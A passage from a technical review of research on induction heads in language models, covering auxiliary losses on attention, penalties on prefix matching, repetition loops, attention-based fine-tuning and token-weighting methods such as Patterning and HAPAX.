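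If the stepping-stone account is right, an auxiliary objective could help few-shot learning indirectly by producing more induction heads early on. But a loss term that rewards certain heads for prefix matching throughout training might hurt few-shot learning by stopping those heads from turning into function-vector heads, in which case it would be better to switch the term off after the circuit has formed. To test the account, Yin and Steinhardt suggest removing induction heads *during* training, and *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) takes a similar approach by training on text in which copying can't predict the next token.

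### Copying tokens and copying meanings

Copying covers at least two abilities. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes token induction heads, which copy one token at a time, from concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word.

The search for concept heads used words made of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". When the word has appeared once and is about to appear again, a token head should raise the probability of "w". If a head's output at this point also makes "ax" more likely one step later, that output probably represents the whole word. The heads that did this tended to attend to the end of the earlier word, whereas token heads attended to the next token to be copied.

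The researchers then gave Llama-2-7b lists of ten words, each followed by a second list to complete, and disabled one set of heads at a time. Without token heads, the model could no longer copy lists of random tokens, but it could still translate words and give synonyms and antonyms. Disabling concept heads made it worse at those three tasks but not at verbatim copying. The model could still copy ordinary English words with either set disabled, since the other set is enough for that.

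With 32 token heads disabled, Llama-2-7b began to paraphrase passages it would otherwise have copied exactly. It turned "my comments to his lines" into "my comments on his lines" and left out "not without pleasure". Llama-3-8b, given a short Python loop to copy, wrote a more compact version meant to do the same thing. Two of the other three models gave results similar to Llama-2-7b's, but the effect was less clear in Pythia-6.9b.

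Concept heads seem to be related to function-vector heads, and in each of the two Llama models, one head scored highest for both roles. But the roles are still distinguishable. When Feucht and colleagues moved the output of concept heads from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese one, the model produced the Spanish prompt's word in Chinese. Moving the output of function-vector heads between translation prompts changed the language but kept the word.

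This matters for the choice of auxiliary objective because the usual prefix-matching score mostly identifies token heads. In Llama-2-7b, a head's attention to the next random token correlated at 0.63 with its measured effect on token copying. Training a model to raise its prefix-matching score would most likely help with unusual names, code and exact quotations. There is much less reason to expect it to improve translation, unless token heads later develop into concept heads. Feucht and colleagues saw signs of this in OLMo-2-7b, but less clearly in Pythia.

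### Repetitive output

Stronger copying could also worsen repetition. Language models sometimes get stuck repeating a phrase, particularly when they always choose the most probable next token. Each repetition gives an induction head another match to copy from, which could make further repetition more likely.

Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models*, blame induction heads that dominate the output. They divide the contributions to the model's logits into a part from induction heads and a part from other heads, and compare their sizes:

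τ = ‖induction part‖ / (‖induction part‖ + ‖other part‖)

If the two parts have sizes 6.5 and 3.5, then τ is 0.65, the level at which Wang and colleagues call the heads "toxic". In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, τ rose sharply during runaway repetition but stayed fairly low on ordinary benchmarks. The model's predictions also narrowed to a few tokens, and did so more than five times as fast when τ was at least 0.65 as when it was below 0.5.

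Their remedy divides the output of each induction head by log(t + 2), where t is the generation step. At step 512 the divisor is about 6.2, which would bring a τ of 0.65 down to about 0.23. They report that this controlled repetition and barely affected the quality of ordinary text: perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rose from 2.21 to 2.25.

This is weak evidence that induction heads *cause* the loops. Heads that copy will contribute more when there is more to copy, whatever started the repetition. The theoretical argument also assumes that a large share of the logits' size leads to a similarly large share of the probability, which need not be true. Wang withdrew the paper in December 2025, saying it needed to be refined.

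Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, more carefully compare loops that a model falls into on its own with the same loops produced by copying. They gave Pythia-1.4b the openings of 16,000 natural sentences and always took the most probable next token. About 82% of the continuations eventually looped. For each loop they kept, they built a second prompt that contained the repeated phrase twice, so that the model produced the same loop by copying.

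The model produced the same output in different ways for the two kinds of prompt. With the copying prompts, its confidence was low at first and it relied on a few heads, whereas with the natural prompts its confidence was high from the start and many heads each contributed a little. Two heads were important in both cases, but after natural prompts they became fully active only once the phrase had appeared about twice. Copying may therefore keep a loop going after something else has started it.

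Other evidence points to more than one cause of repetition. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) found that, in Pythia and LLaMA, individual neurons that become active during repetition did not line up closely with the layers containing induction heads. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, describes a continuing disagreement over whether repetitive training text or the trained network's copying circuits cause it. In that study, Pythia and GPT-Neo models of similar size, trained on the same collection of text, differed in whether they settled into repeating a single token. Training text and size therefore don't determine the outcome by themselves, but the comparison can't identify what does. Checking for loops would still be sensible in any model trained to copy more strongly.

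### Five tests for an intervention

A training method could make induction heads look better without improving the model. Five tests, each comparing the model with one trained in the ordinary way, would help show whether the model itself has improved.

1. **Head scores.** Measure prefix matching throughout training, using the same threshold for both models. Scores at the end can't show whether the circuit formed earlier.

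2. **Copying accuracy.** Test whether the model can continue repeated random tokens, including long sequences. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) shows why head scores are not enough. Models with a separate component for copying did better at this than ordinary models, yet had 4 induction heads where the ordinary models had 13–15.

3. **Dependence on the heads.** Disable the induction heads and compare the damage with that from disabling random heads in the same layers. If a method doubles the scores but removing the heads does no more harm than before, the model may not be using the extra induction. It is worth running the test both with and without sparing function-vector heads, and removing larger groups in case other heads step in. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) applies a test of this kind to models trained on synthetic copying data.

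4. **Few-shot performance.** Report extractive and abstractive tasks separately. A larger fall in loss over the course of a text is no substitute for this test.

5. **Loss on ordinary text at matched compute.** Compare only the next-token loss, leaving out any auxiliary term. If the extra objective makes each training step 10% more expensive, the ordinary model should get 10% more steps. The loss itself matters here, as well as how much it falls with context. The looped model that Kapl and colleagues trained gained more from context than the ordinary model, but it started from worse predictions and still had a higher loss at the end of the text.

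## Loss terms on attention patterns and head outputs

The most direct way to train for the induction circuit is to add a loss term for each of its three parts: previous-token attention, prefix matching and copying. No one appears to have published a pre-training run that directly rewards prefix matching. But researchers have penalised prefix matching during pre-training, rewarded other attention patterns, and rewarded an induction-like pattern after pre-training. These experiments give some idea of what rewarding prefix matching during pre-training would do.

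### A term for each part

The full objective would be:

L = L_next + λ1 · L_prev + λ2 · L_match + λ3 · L_copy

L_prev falls as a chosen head in an early layer attends more to the position just before:

L_prev = 1 − (1/(T−1)) · Σ α(t, t−1), for t = 2 to T

This term works on any text, since every token after the first has a predecessor. If the theory of how the circuit forms is right, this term could be the most useful of the three early in training.

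L_match turns the prefix-matching score of a chosen head h in a later layer into a loss, again using s random tokens and their repeat:

L_match = 1 − score(h)

The exact form of this term affects how fast it trains the head. A head converts its match scores into attention weights with a softmax, so the slope of a weight α with respect to its own score is α(1 − α). For an untrained head with s = 50, both the weight and the slope are about 0.014, so a loss that averages 1 − α hardly changes the head at first. Averaging −log α instead makes the size of the slope 1 − α, or about 0.99, which is some 70 times larger.

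L_copy rewards a head for raising the probability of the tokens it attends to. To compute it, pass the head's output at position t through the model's final layer as if no other component had contributed, which gives a probability q_t for every token in the vocabulary. Then:

L_copy = −(1/T) · Σ_t Σ_j α(t, j) · log q_t(token at j)

Suppose a head puts 0.8 of its attention on c and 0.1 each on a and b, and its output gives c a probability of 0.5 and the other two 0.25 each. The loss at that position is about 0.83. It would fall to about 0.64 if the output probabilities matched the attention weights.

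The copying term should treat the attention weights as constants, so that it trains only what the head writes. Otherwise the head could lower the loss by putting all its attention on any single token, such as the current one, and copying it. It also makes sense to apply the term only where there is an earlier match. Heads with nothing to match often attend mainly to the first token of the text, and applying the term everywhere would train them to copy that token.

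The copying term matters because a head can match well without copying. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Kerem Şahin and colleagues found that two of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in an ordinary one-billion-parameter model lowered the probability of the token they should have copied. In a second model, trained with no loss on tokens that induction could predict, six of the top ten did so.

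Şahin and colleagues measured this by ablating each head at the last position and recording how much the probability of the correct token changed. This measure could also serve as a loss that captures effects passing through later layers, which L_copy misses. But it needs an extra partial run of the model for each head, so it would be practical for only a few heads.

### Which text and which positions

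Random sequences make it clear which position a head should attend to, but they add text for the model to process, so training takes roughly 5% more compute if they make up 5% of all tokens. Using natural text avoids this extra compute, but common fast implementations of attention never store the full set of attention weights, so reading them out takes additional memory and time.

Random sequences also allow a shortcut if s, the distance between repeats, never changes. With s = 50, a head could get a perfect score by always attending 49 tokens back, without comparing any tokens. Varying s removes this shortcut.

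On natural text, the loss term needs a rule for which repeats to reward. In the earlier example, A B C D E F A B E F, rewarding attention to C at the second B would train the head to attend to a token that gives the wrong prediction. The reward could instead apply only where the next token also repeats, which here means at the second A and the second E. If a token has several earlier matches, the term could sum the attention to the tokens that follow them, so that the head can divide its attention among those tokens freely.

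Papers define the prefix-matching score differently, so the choice of target position needs care. For a sequence A B … A, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) measures attention from the second A to the *first A*, while other studies measure attention to B. Either score might be good enough to show that a head is finding repeats, but training a head to attend to the first A would be a mistake. The model reads only from left to right, so the vector at the first A contains nothing about the B that comes after it, and a head that attends there can't copy B.

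### Why averaging over all heads is a poor target

The simplest way to avoid choosing heads is to average the prefix-matching score over every head in the model. With H heads, raising any head's score by 0.1 raises the average by 0.1/H, whether the model has no induction heads or fifty. Rewarding the average therefore keeps pushing every head towards prefix matching.

The ordinary model that Şahin and colleagues trained had 128 heads, 12 of which scored above 0.8 at some point in training. If 12 heads score 0.8 and the other 116 score 0.02, the average is about 0.09, so a loss of 1 minus the average is about 0.91. A model with plenty of induction heads would have almost as high a loss as a model with none, and the easiest way to lower the loss would be to turn heads that do something else into induction heads.

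Some of those heads are part of the circuit. Heads in the first layer can't match prefixes. In later layers, a head that puts 0.9 of its attention on the previous token has at most 0.1 left for an earlier match, because attention weights sum to 1. In natural text, the same position can both repeat an earlier token and be matched by a later one, so the averaged term would weaken the previous-token heads that prefix matching depends on.

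Induction heads also differ in how long a match they need. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compares two in the same model. Head 5.5 responds when a single token repeats, while head 5.1 mostly requires a match of two or more tokens. When the researchers took real examples of longer matches and changed a token so that only one still matched, head 5.1's average score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43. Head 5.1's selectivity is probably useful, since a longer match is better evidence that the same continuation will follow, but rewarding every one-token match would train the head to lose it.

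To avoid the problem, one can choose a few heads in advance, with the previous-token head in an earlier layer than the induction heads. One can also reward only the highest-scoring head, or cap the reward at a score of, for example, 0.8 and stop adding heads once there are enough. Each method requires a guess about how many heads the model needs.

The choice of heads may matter less if it follows tendencies the heads have from the start. Şahin and colleagues took the output of the fifth layer, which contained a previous-token head, from a model after 5,000 training steps and inserted it into the same model at its random starting weights. The highest prefix-matching score in the untrained later layers rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The three heads that scored highest in this test also ranked among the top five at the end of ordinary training. A similar test could pick out promising heads, but it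 requires a partly trained copy of the model.

### Rewards for other attention patterns

The clearest success for a reward on attention in pre-training comes from *Guiding Attention for Self-Supervised Learning with Transformers*. Ameet Deshpande and Karthik Narasimhan, who wrote it, gave each guided head a target pattern P, such as 1 for the previous position and 0 everywhere else. They then penalised the squared difference between the head's attention and the target:

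L_attn = Σ (α(p, q) − P(p, q))², over all pairs of positions p and q

In their main set-up, they guided half the heads in each layer. Of these, one attended to the next token, one to the previous token, and the rest to the first token of the text. The heads learned these patterns much sooner than the model learned language, so the weight on the guidance term fell steadily to zero during training.

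After a day of training on English, the loss of a guided 16-layer model had fallen from 11 to 2.5, while the unguided model was still at 6.5. Previous-token and next-token attention gave most of the benefit. Leaving out both raised the loss after 100,000 steps from 2.99 to 7.74, while leaving out any one of the other patterns changed it by at most 0.04. This result is encouraging for L_prev, although these models were bidirectional and did not need an induction circuit in the usual sense.

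Much of the improvement came from cases where training stalled without guidance. In five of nine combinations of language and model size, only the guided model made real progress. Both 8-layer English models trained well, and the guided one ended with a slightly higher validation loss (2.43 against 2.41). Guidance may help less when a pre-training recipe already works reliably.

Guiding attention also made the best single head worse at linking a pronoun or other expression to what it referred to. The best head's accuracy was 0.68 in an ordinary 12-layer model, 0.28 with half the heads guided, and 0.21 with all of them guided. An untrained model scored 0.50. Yet both guided models predicted text better than the ordinary one, with losses of 2.29 and 2.31 against 2.47. The models may have handled reference in some other way, but the result is a good reason to test specific abilities after guiding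 attention.

Rewarding an attention pattern can also help at first and do harm later. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied heads that connect grammatically related words in BERT, another bidirectional model. These heads appear abruptly in ordinary training, and the model's grammatical abilities improve soon afterwards, much as in-context learning improves alongside induction heads. The researchers added a loss term that rewarded attention between related words in some models and penalized it in others.

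The reward made these heads develop sooner and improved predictions early in training, but the final model was worse than one trained normally. A penalty throughout training also harmed the final model and prevented it from acquiring the more complex grammatical abilities. Penalising the pattern for only the first 3,000 steps gave the best results. That model was still better at 100,000 steps, although its advantage was no longer significant after longer training.

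Chen and colleagues concluded that syntactic attention competes with other useful strategies, so learning it too early can keep a model from learning them. Whether early induction heads have the same effect is unknown. But the experiment is a serious warning for this proposal, because the reward changed the heads and early loss as intended and still produced a worse model. Deshpande and Narasimhan phased out their guidance, which may partly explain why their models did better, though the two studies also rewarded different patterns.

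### Penalising prefix matching

Two groups have applied a term like L_match with the opposite sign to suppress induction heads. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, studied why language models become worse at predicting human reading times after a certain point in training. They suspected the cause was the phase change in which induction heads form, so they tried to prevent it in GPT-2 models with two layers and eight heads per layer.

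The penalty was λ times the total attention to prefix-matching positions in random sequences. Each sequence was between 50 and 512 tokens long and repeated until it filled 1,024 tokens, so the distance between repeats varied. The researchers first tried alternating between training on ordinary text and applying the penalty, but this made training very unstable. They then added the penalty at every step, with λ set to 0.001 or 0.01.

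Both values of λ suppressed prefix matching. The best head's prefix-matching score jumped after about 64 million tokens in the ordinary model, but stayed near zero in the penalised models throughout training on 10 billion tokens. The penalised models also gained less from context, as measured by the fall in loss between early and late positions in natural text. At around 64 million tokens this gain dropped sharply and briefly became negative, perhaps because copying had started to emerge and the penalty then counteracted it. Even a small λ can therefore suppress prefix matching throughout pre-training, at least in a tiny model. But Aoyama and Wilcox didn't test copying separately, so the experiment can't show how much of it survived.

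Şahin and colleagues did test copying, and found that it survived. They added λ times the average prefix-matching score over all heads:

L_penalty = λ · (1/H) · Σ score(h), over all H heads

They first computed the score on random repeated sequences, which the model processed separately from its training text. The model overfitted to these sequences by avoiding prefix matching on them, while the attention pattern and the copying remained intact on natural language.

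Next, they applied the penalty to real repeats in the training text. This time the prefix-matching score fell on both natural and random text, but the heads' attention had shifted by one position, and the model could still learn to copy random sequences at both penalty strengths they tested.

In the text a b c d a b, an ordinary induction head at the second b attends to c, at position 3. The penalty discourages this, but a previous-token head has also stored "previous token: c" at d, in position 4. A head in a later layer can attend to d, read that information and predict c. To find position 4, it needs information from other heads that b is two tokens before that position. Şahin and colleagues report the shift in attention but not this exact mechanism, though it is the most natural way for the copying to work.

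By contrast, when Crosbie and Shutova blocked the induction pattern in trained models, performance dropped sharply because the models had no opportunity to adapt. During training, the next-token loss keeps rewarding copying, so gradient descent can find another way to do it. Şahin and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, where a system meets an objective as written but defeats its purpose. They stopped trying to control attention and instead changed what the model gained from copying. A two-layer network has fewer alternative ways to copy, which might explain why the penalty reduced the use of context in Aoyama and Wilcox's models.

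Rewarding a model for its prefix-matching score might raise the score without improving copying, though this is an inference, since no one has run the experiment. If a model can copy well with a low score, it can presumably also copy badly with a high one. For example, it could match prefixes on random sequences but ignore repeats in real text, or attend to the right token without writing anything useful to the residual stream.

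The inference has limits, because a penalty and a reward relate differently to the next-token loss. The penalty opposed copying while the next-token loss favoured it, so training strongly favoured ways of copying that avoided the penalty. A reward for prefix matching mostly agrees with the next-token loss, at least where repeats are reliable, so there is less pressure to evade it. The bigger risk with a reward is that the model satisfies it with prefix matching in heads or on text where the matching contributes little. Adding L_copy and requiring the matching to work on natural text would both reduce that risk.

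### Resetting induction heads

Şahin and colleagues also tried to remove induction heads by randomly reinitializing a head's weights whenever its prefix-matching score rose above 0.3 during training. The model continued to train, but it produced more induction heads. In a model with 160 million parameters, about three times as many heads scored above 0.25 as in ordinary training. They used a threshold of 0.25 because any head that passed 0.3 was soon reset.

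In a second version, they also reset the optimiser's running averages of recent gradients for the weights in those heads. The optimiser uses these averages to set the size of each update. With this added reset, training stalled, and prefix-matching scores rose in every head.

These results show that ordinary text strongly favours induction, and that the number of induction heads isn't fixed by the text or the architecture, since a disturbance during training can triple it. The extra heads are not evidence of a better model. The rule destroyed any head that became strong, so several weaker heads may have been performing the induction that one or two would normally perform. An auxiliary objective could also look successful just by spreading induction across more heads, if it is judged by the number of heads above a low threshold.

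### Attention Behavior Fine-Tuning

The best evidence that rewarding an attention pattern can improve in-context learning comes from models that were already pre-trained. *Mechanistic Fine-tuning for In-context Learning* (Cho, Luo and colleagues, 2025) introduced Attention Behavior Fine-Tuning, which trains a model to attend to the correct answers in a few-shot prompt. The loss does not depend on the model's final prediction.

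Each training prompt contains four labelled examples, such as film reviews marked "positive" or "negative", and a new item to label. The model has to give its answer at the last token, and the method uses the attention from that token to the four labels.

1. Add up each head's attention to the four labels. If the total exceeds k/(k + log n), where k is the number of examples and n is the number of tokens in the prompt, treat the head as an induction head. For four examples and 100 tokens, the threshold is about 0.47 with natural logarithms. All other heads get a loss of zero.
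2. For each remaining head, compute

   L_head = A · Σ α(wrong labels) + B · Σ (1 − α(correct labels))

   where A sets the penalty for attending to wrong labels and B the reward for attending to correct ones.
3. Use the gradient to update only the query and key weights, which determine where heads attend. What the heads write stays the same.

Suppose the correct answer is "positive", and a head gives 0.3 and 0.2 of its attention to the two "positive" labels and 0.2 and 0.1 to the two "negative" ones. With A = 0.5 and B = 1, the starting values in the study, the loss is 0.5 × 0.3 + (0.7 + 0.8) = 1.65. Moving 0.1 of the attention from a wrong label to a correct one lowers it to 1.5.

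This is a looser target than prefix matching. The new review need not repeat anything in the prompt, and the head has to attend to examples with the right label, so the model must represent some of the review's meaning. The loss also uses the correct answer for every training prompt, so it trains the model on a particular task as well as a general attention pattern.

Cho and colleagues tested nine models, from 0.8 to 56 billion parameters, on eight classification datasets covering sentiment, question types, subjectivity, emotion and hate speech. They trained on 512 prompts per dataset. Average accuracy rose in all nine models. The largest gain was in GPT2-XL, from 50.1% to 67.7%, and the smallest was in a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, from 78.8% to 81.0%. Llama-3-8B improved from 66.6% to 80.2%. Most of that gain came from tasks where its accuracy had been low. On subjectivity it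 rose from 62.3% to 92.7%, while on one set of film reviews it stayed at about 93%.

The method outperformed two earlier methods that used millions of training samples, but those taught in-context learning in general, whereas this one trained on the task in question. A fairer comparison is with end-to-end fine-tuning, which trains on the model's final answer to the same kind of prompts. The table gives average accuracy in percent on the task used for training and on the other tasks.

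| Model | Before tuning | Attention loss, same task | End-to-end, same task | Attention loss, other tasks | End-to-end, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 8B | 66.0 | 72.5 | 78.3 | 64.3 | 61.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 15B | 72.6 | 78.2 | 78.3 | 67.2 | 63.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 33B | 75.3 | 79.6 | 82.1 | 65.0 | 62.2 |
| Llama-3, 56B | 71.0 | 79.5 | 82.8 | 67.3 | 64.9 |

End-to-end training was more accurate on the training task but took 2.2 to 2.7 times as long as training with the attention loss. Both methods made the models worse at other tasks, though the attention loss did less damage. The attention loss is therefore a faster way to get much of the benefit of ordinary fine-tuning on one task, but it didn't improve in-context learning in general, which a pre-training objective would have to do.

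The study also tested whether every head should receive the loss. With A and B held constant, removing the filter that selects induction heads lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 80.1% to 70.4%. Falcon3-7B's accuracy fell only from 76.9% to 75.6%, and the DeepSeek model's didn't change. This supports the argument against a uniform reward, although the harm depends on the model.

The reward also worked poorly without the penalty (A = 0). Llama-3-8B scored 63.5%, below its accuracy before tuning. The reward increases the number of heads that pass the filter, and those heads then receive the reward too, so the number keeps growing. The penalty spreads attention out and reduces the number. Cho and colleagues therefore added a controller that adjusts A during training to keep the number of induction heads steady. This raised accuracy slightly in Llama-3-8B and by several points in the DeepSeek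 model. A plain reward for prefix matching in pre-training has nothing to limit the number of heads, and might need a similar control.

Finally, Cho and colleagues tested whether end-to-end training already includes the attention objective. They fine-tuned GPT2-XL on a sentiment task with each method and blended the two sets of weights in varying proportions. None of the blends performed badly, which suggests that both solutions lie in the same low-loss region. If the solutions were very different, some blends should have performed badly. End-to-end training had also shifted attention towards the correct labels, although its loss had no attention term. A version of GPT2-Large trained end-to-end on millions of prompts from many tasks gave a similar result when blended.

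They conclude that the end-to-end objective contains the attention objective, and that text formatted as few-shot prompts may naturally encourage induction heads. The blending test is fairly weak evidence, since two short rounds of fine-tuning from the same starting weights could easily end up in the same region even if the model learned different things in each. The change in attention is more persuasive. If it holds generally, an attention loss mostly speeds up a change that training on the right text would produce anyway.

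That speed-up is easier to get in a finished model than at the start of pre-training. Llama-3-8B already has heads that recognise labels and copy them, so small changes to its query and key weights are enough to redirect attention. At the start of pre-training, the other two parts of the circuit don't exist yet. L_match would probably achieve much less at that stage than Attention Behavior Fine-Tuning does later, unless L_prev and L_copy trained those parts at the same time.

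## Weighting repeated tokens in the next-token loss

An attention loss rewards a pattern that usually goes with copying. Developers can instead reward successful copying directly. They keep the text and the model the same but change how much each token counts in the next-token loss:

L_w = −Σ w_t · log p(x_t | all earlier tokens) / Σ w_t

When every weight w_t is 1, this is the ordinary next-token loss. A weight of 0 masks the token in the loss, so the model is not trained to predict it but still uses it as context for later tokens. A weight of 4 makes an error on the token count four times as much as it would with a weight of 1.

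Weighting repeated tokens avoids some of the problems with attention losses. Nobody has to choose heads or target positions, and a model can't lower the loss by attending to the right token but failing to predict it. The weighted loss also trains previous-token attention, matching and copying together. But it doesn't supply any of those parts early, so it may speed up learning less than attention losses do. In the toy model where all three parts start at 0.01, multiplying the gain from the circuit by 4 cuts the wait from 99 time units to about 25, while fixing one part in place cuts it to 4.6.

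### Which tokens to weight

In the text "the cat sat. the cat ran", with each word and full stop as one token, only the second "cat" completes a repeated pair. Induction can predict it because "cat" followed "the" earlier. Induction can't predict the second "the", because the full stop before it hasn't occurred earlier. At "ran", the circuit would wrongly promote "sat".

The first token has nothing before it, which leaves six predictions. If they all count equally, the second "cat" has 17% of the total weight. Its share rises to 29% with a weight of 2 and 44% with a weight of 4.

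Repeated token pairs are common in real text. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, found that 22.7% of tokens in a collection of educational web pages completed a pair that had already occurred in the same context. In part of the Pile, a more varied collection, the figure was 40.8%. Many of these are pairs like "of the", whose second token a model can predict without using the earlier occurrence. When the researchers counted only rare pairs, with at most 1,250 occurrences per 10 billion tokens, the figures fell to 1.7% and 3.8%.

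The definition therefore strongly affects how far the objective moves from ordinary training. A weight of 4 on 40% of tokens gives those tokens 73% of the total weight, while a weight of 5 on 1.7% of tokens gives them only 8%.

### How weighting changes the best prediction

Suppose that after a certain kind of repeated token, the earlier continuation returns 30% of the time. Under the ordinary loss, the best probability for that continuation is 0.3. If tokens that complete a repeated pair have a weight of 4, the repeats count for 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 and everything else for 0.7, so the best probability rises to 1.2/1.9, or about 0.63.

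For the circuit, a weight of 4 resembles training on text with a reliability of 0.63 instead of 0.3. In the study of frequency and reliability, induction heads formed only above a reliability of about 0.37 when 10% of tokens were repeats. A weight of 4 might therefore produce induction heads on text where they otherwise wouldn't form, though nobody has tested this.

However, this weighting makes the model assign too much probability to repetition in ordinary text. In this example, its loss on whether the pair will repeat rises from 0.61 to 0.84 nats. A bigger model or longer training wouldn't fix this, because the weighted loss is minimized at the wrong probability. This happens because the weight depends on which token comes next. Giving every prediction after a repeated token the same weight, whether or not the pair repeats, would avoid the problem but leave the effective reliability at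 0.3.

Masking repeated pairs with a weight of 0 trains the model not to copy, because the loss is then lowest when the model assigns repeats zero probability.

### Patterning

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, used token weights to strengthen and weaken the induction circuit in a small language model. Most work on selecting or weighting training data aims to improve a score, such as loss or benchmark accuracy. Wang and Murfet target internal structure instead, because models that score equally well may work differently inside and so behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. They consider this important for AI alignment.

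They illustrate the point with transformers that classify strings of brackets. A model can fit all the training examples by checking either that there are equal numbers of opening and closing brackets or that the brackets nest properly. The two rules give different answers only on strings such as ")(", and the training set contains none. Under ordinary training, some models learned the counting rule and others learned the nesting rule. After Wang and Murfet added extra examples that were almost properly nested, all 100 retrained models followed the counting rule.

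They chose which tokens to weight in the language model by measuring *susceptibilities*, which describe how each attention head relates to each token.

1. Take a trained model and choose one head. Keep all other weights fixed and make many small random changes to that head, mostly ones that don't raise the overall loss much.
2. For each token in a sample of text, record how its loss varies along with the overall loss.
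3. If changes that make the token harder to predict also tend to hurt the model overall, the susceptibility is negative. If changes that make it *easier* to predict tend to hurt the model overall, the susceptibility is positive.

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) interpret a negative susceptibility as a sign that the head helps predict the token, and a positive one as a sign that the head suppresses it. Susceptibilities also estimate how a measurement of the head would change if the token counted slightly more in training, which makes them useful for choosing loss weights.

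Let dh be a list of small changes to the weights of tokens, and dμ the resulting changes in the measurements of the heads. Then:

dμ = χ · dh

Here χ is a table of susceptibilities with a row for each head and a column for each token. To go the other way, from a desired change in the heads to a change in the data, Wang and Murfet use:

dh = χ† · dμ

The pseudoinverse of χ, written χ†, gives the smallest change in the data that produces the desired change in the heads, or comes as close to it as possible.

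The calculation is simple when the target matches one of the main patterns in the table χ. Singular value decomposition finds these patterns by splitting χ into pairs, each linking a pattern in the data to a pattern in the heads with a certain strength. If the strength is 0.5, moving the heads by 0.1 along their pattern requires changing the data by 0.2 along the matching pattern, with no other change to the data.

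In this model, the second-strongest match between a data pattern and a pattern in the attention heads links repeated token pairs to the induction circuit, so strengthening the circuit comes down to giving that one data pattern more weight. In an abstract about the enzyme phospholipase, for example, rare biological terms score strongly on the data pattern, but only from their second appearance onward. The match is imperfect because the data pattern contrasts repeated pairs with word endings, while the pattern in the heads contrasts the induction circuit with the rest of the model.

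#### Results with four weights

Each model had 3 million parameters and two attention-only layers with eight heads each. Wang and Murfet gave the tokens that scored most strongly on the induction pattern a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4. Tokens that scored on the opposite side kept a weight of 1, and those in between got intermediate weights. They trained four models with different random seeds for each setting.

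With a weight of 0, induction heads almost completely failed to form. With weights of 2 and 4, they formed earlier than in ordinary training and ended with higher prefix-matching scores. Previous-token heads followed much the same pattern, although nothing in the loss specifically targeted them. Ordinary training usually produced one induction head and sometimes two, while training with a weight of 4 often produced three.

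This is the most direct evidence that a change to the pre-training loss can produce earlier, stronger and more numerous induction heads. The change passes the first of the five tests for an intervention, on head scores, but fails the last, on general loss. Wang and Murfet compared one model from each setting on the original text, and the ordinary model had the lowest loss and the model with a weight of 0 had the highest. The model with a weight of 4 began to fall behind the ordinary one earlier than the others, possibly because its circuit formed earlier and its weights were more extreme.

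One would expect some of that increase in loss from a model that overestimates repetition, so it doesn't show that the extra heads themselves do harm. To separate these two effects, one could return all the token weights to 1 late in training and see whether the loss recovers while the heads remain.

The method also uses far more compute than it could save. Training the model took the equivalent of about 15 million forward passes (single runs of the model on a piece of text). Measuring the susceptibilities for the induction experiment took about 7.7 billion, roughly 500 times as many. Wang and Murfet suggest training a second model to predict the susceptibilities with less compute. For induction, a simple search for rare repeated pairs would take almost no compute and would probably find many of the same tokens. Measuring susceptibilities makes more sense for structures whose training data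 nobody can identify by inspection.

### HAPAX

The largest experiments with token weights aimed to reduce copying instead. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin and colleagues wanted to know whether models need induction heads to learn abstractive tasks. Penalising prefix-matching attention did not stop their models from copying (see the previous section), so they removed the incentive to copy. They call the method HAPAX, after *hapax legomenon*, a word that occurs only once in a text.

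HAPAX masks every token that completes a repeated pair. Position j is in the masked set M if:

(x_(i−1), x_i) = (x_(j−1), x_j) for some earlier position i

The loss is then the average over the set U of all other positions:

L_HAPAX = −(1/|U|) · Σ log p(x_t | all earlier tokens), for t in U

In "the cat sat. the cat ran", the loss excludes only the second "cat". If the whole phrase "the cat sat" occurs twice, the loss excludes the second "cat" and the second "sat", but still includes the second "the" because induction can't predict where a repeated phrase will begin.

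The rule removes every case in which copying after a repeated token would have been right. In the remaining cases, such as "ran", copying is always wrong, so HAPAX removes the reward for copying and also penalises it. This fits two of the findings. Accuracy on repeated passages of natural text fell during training, and most of the top prefix-matching heads lowered the probability of the token they should have copied.

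#### Effects on copying

Şahin and colleagues trained an ordinary model and a HAPAX model, each with one billion parameters, on the same 41.7 billion tokens from the Pile. For the HAPAX model, they masked 31.7% of these tokens. Only one head in the HAPAX model ever reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8, compared with 12 of 128 in the ordinary model. Prefix matching in the HAPAX model also developed gradually, over about 1,800 steps, instead of suddenly.

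At the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy at continuing repeated random tokens was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. It also did worse on all but one of the extractive tasks where the two models differed significantly. For example, when asked to pick the first of three listed words, it was right 19.1% of the time, compared with 94.9% for the ordinary model.

Masking nearly a third of the tokens also gives the model less to learn from, which could have weakened copying by itself. The control for this was a third model, trained for 5,000 steps with the same number of tokens masked at random. At that point, accuracy on repeated random tokens was 93.7% for the ordinary model, 93.5% for the randomly masked one, and 13.3% for HAPAX, so the drop came from the choice of which tokens to mask.

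Some copying seems to have come back later in training. Accuracy was 13.3% at step 5,000. By the end of training it was 66% lower than the ordinary model's, which would be roughly 30% if the ordinary model stayed near 94%. Copying possibly recovered because previous-token heads have other uses, such as joining the pieces of a word, and later heads can match against their output even when copying isn't directly rewarded.

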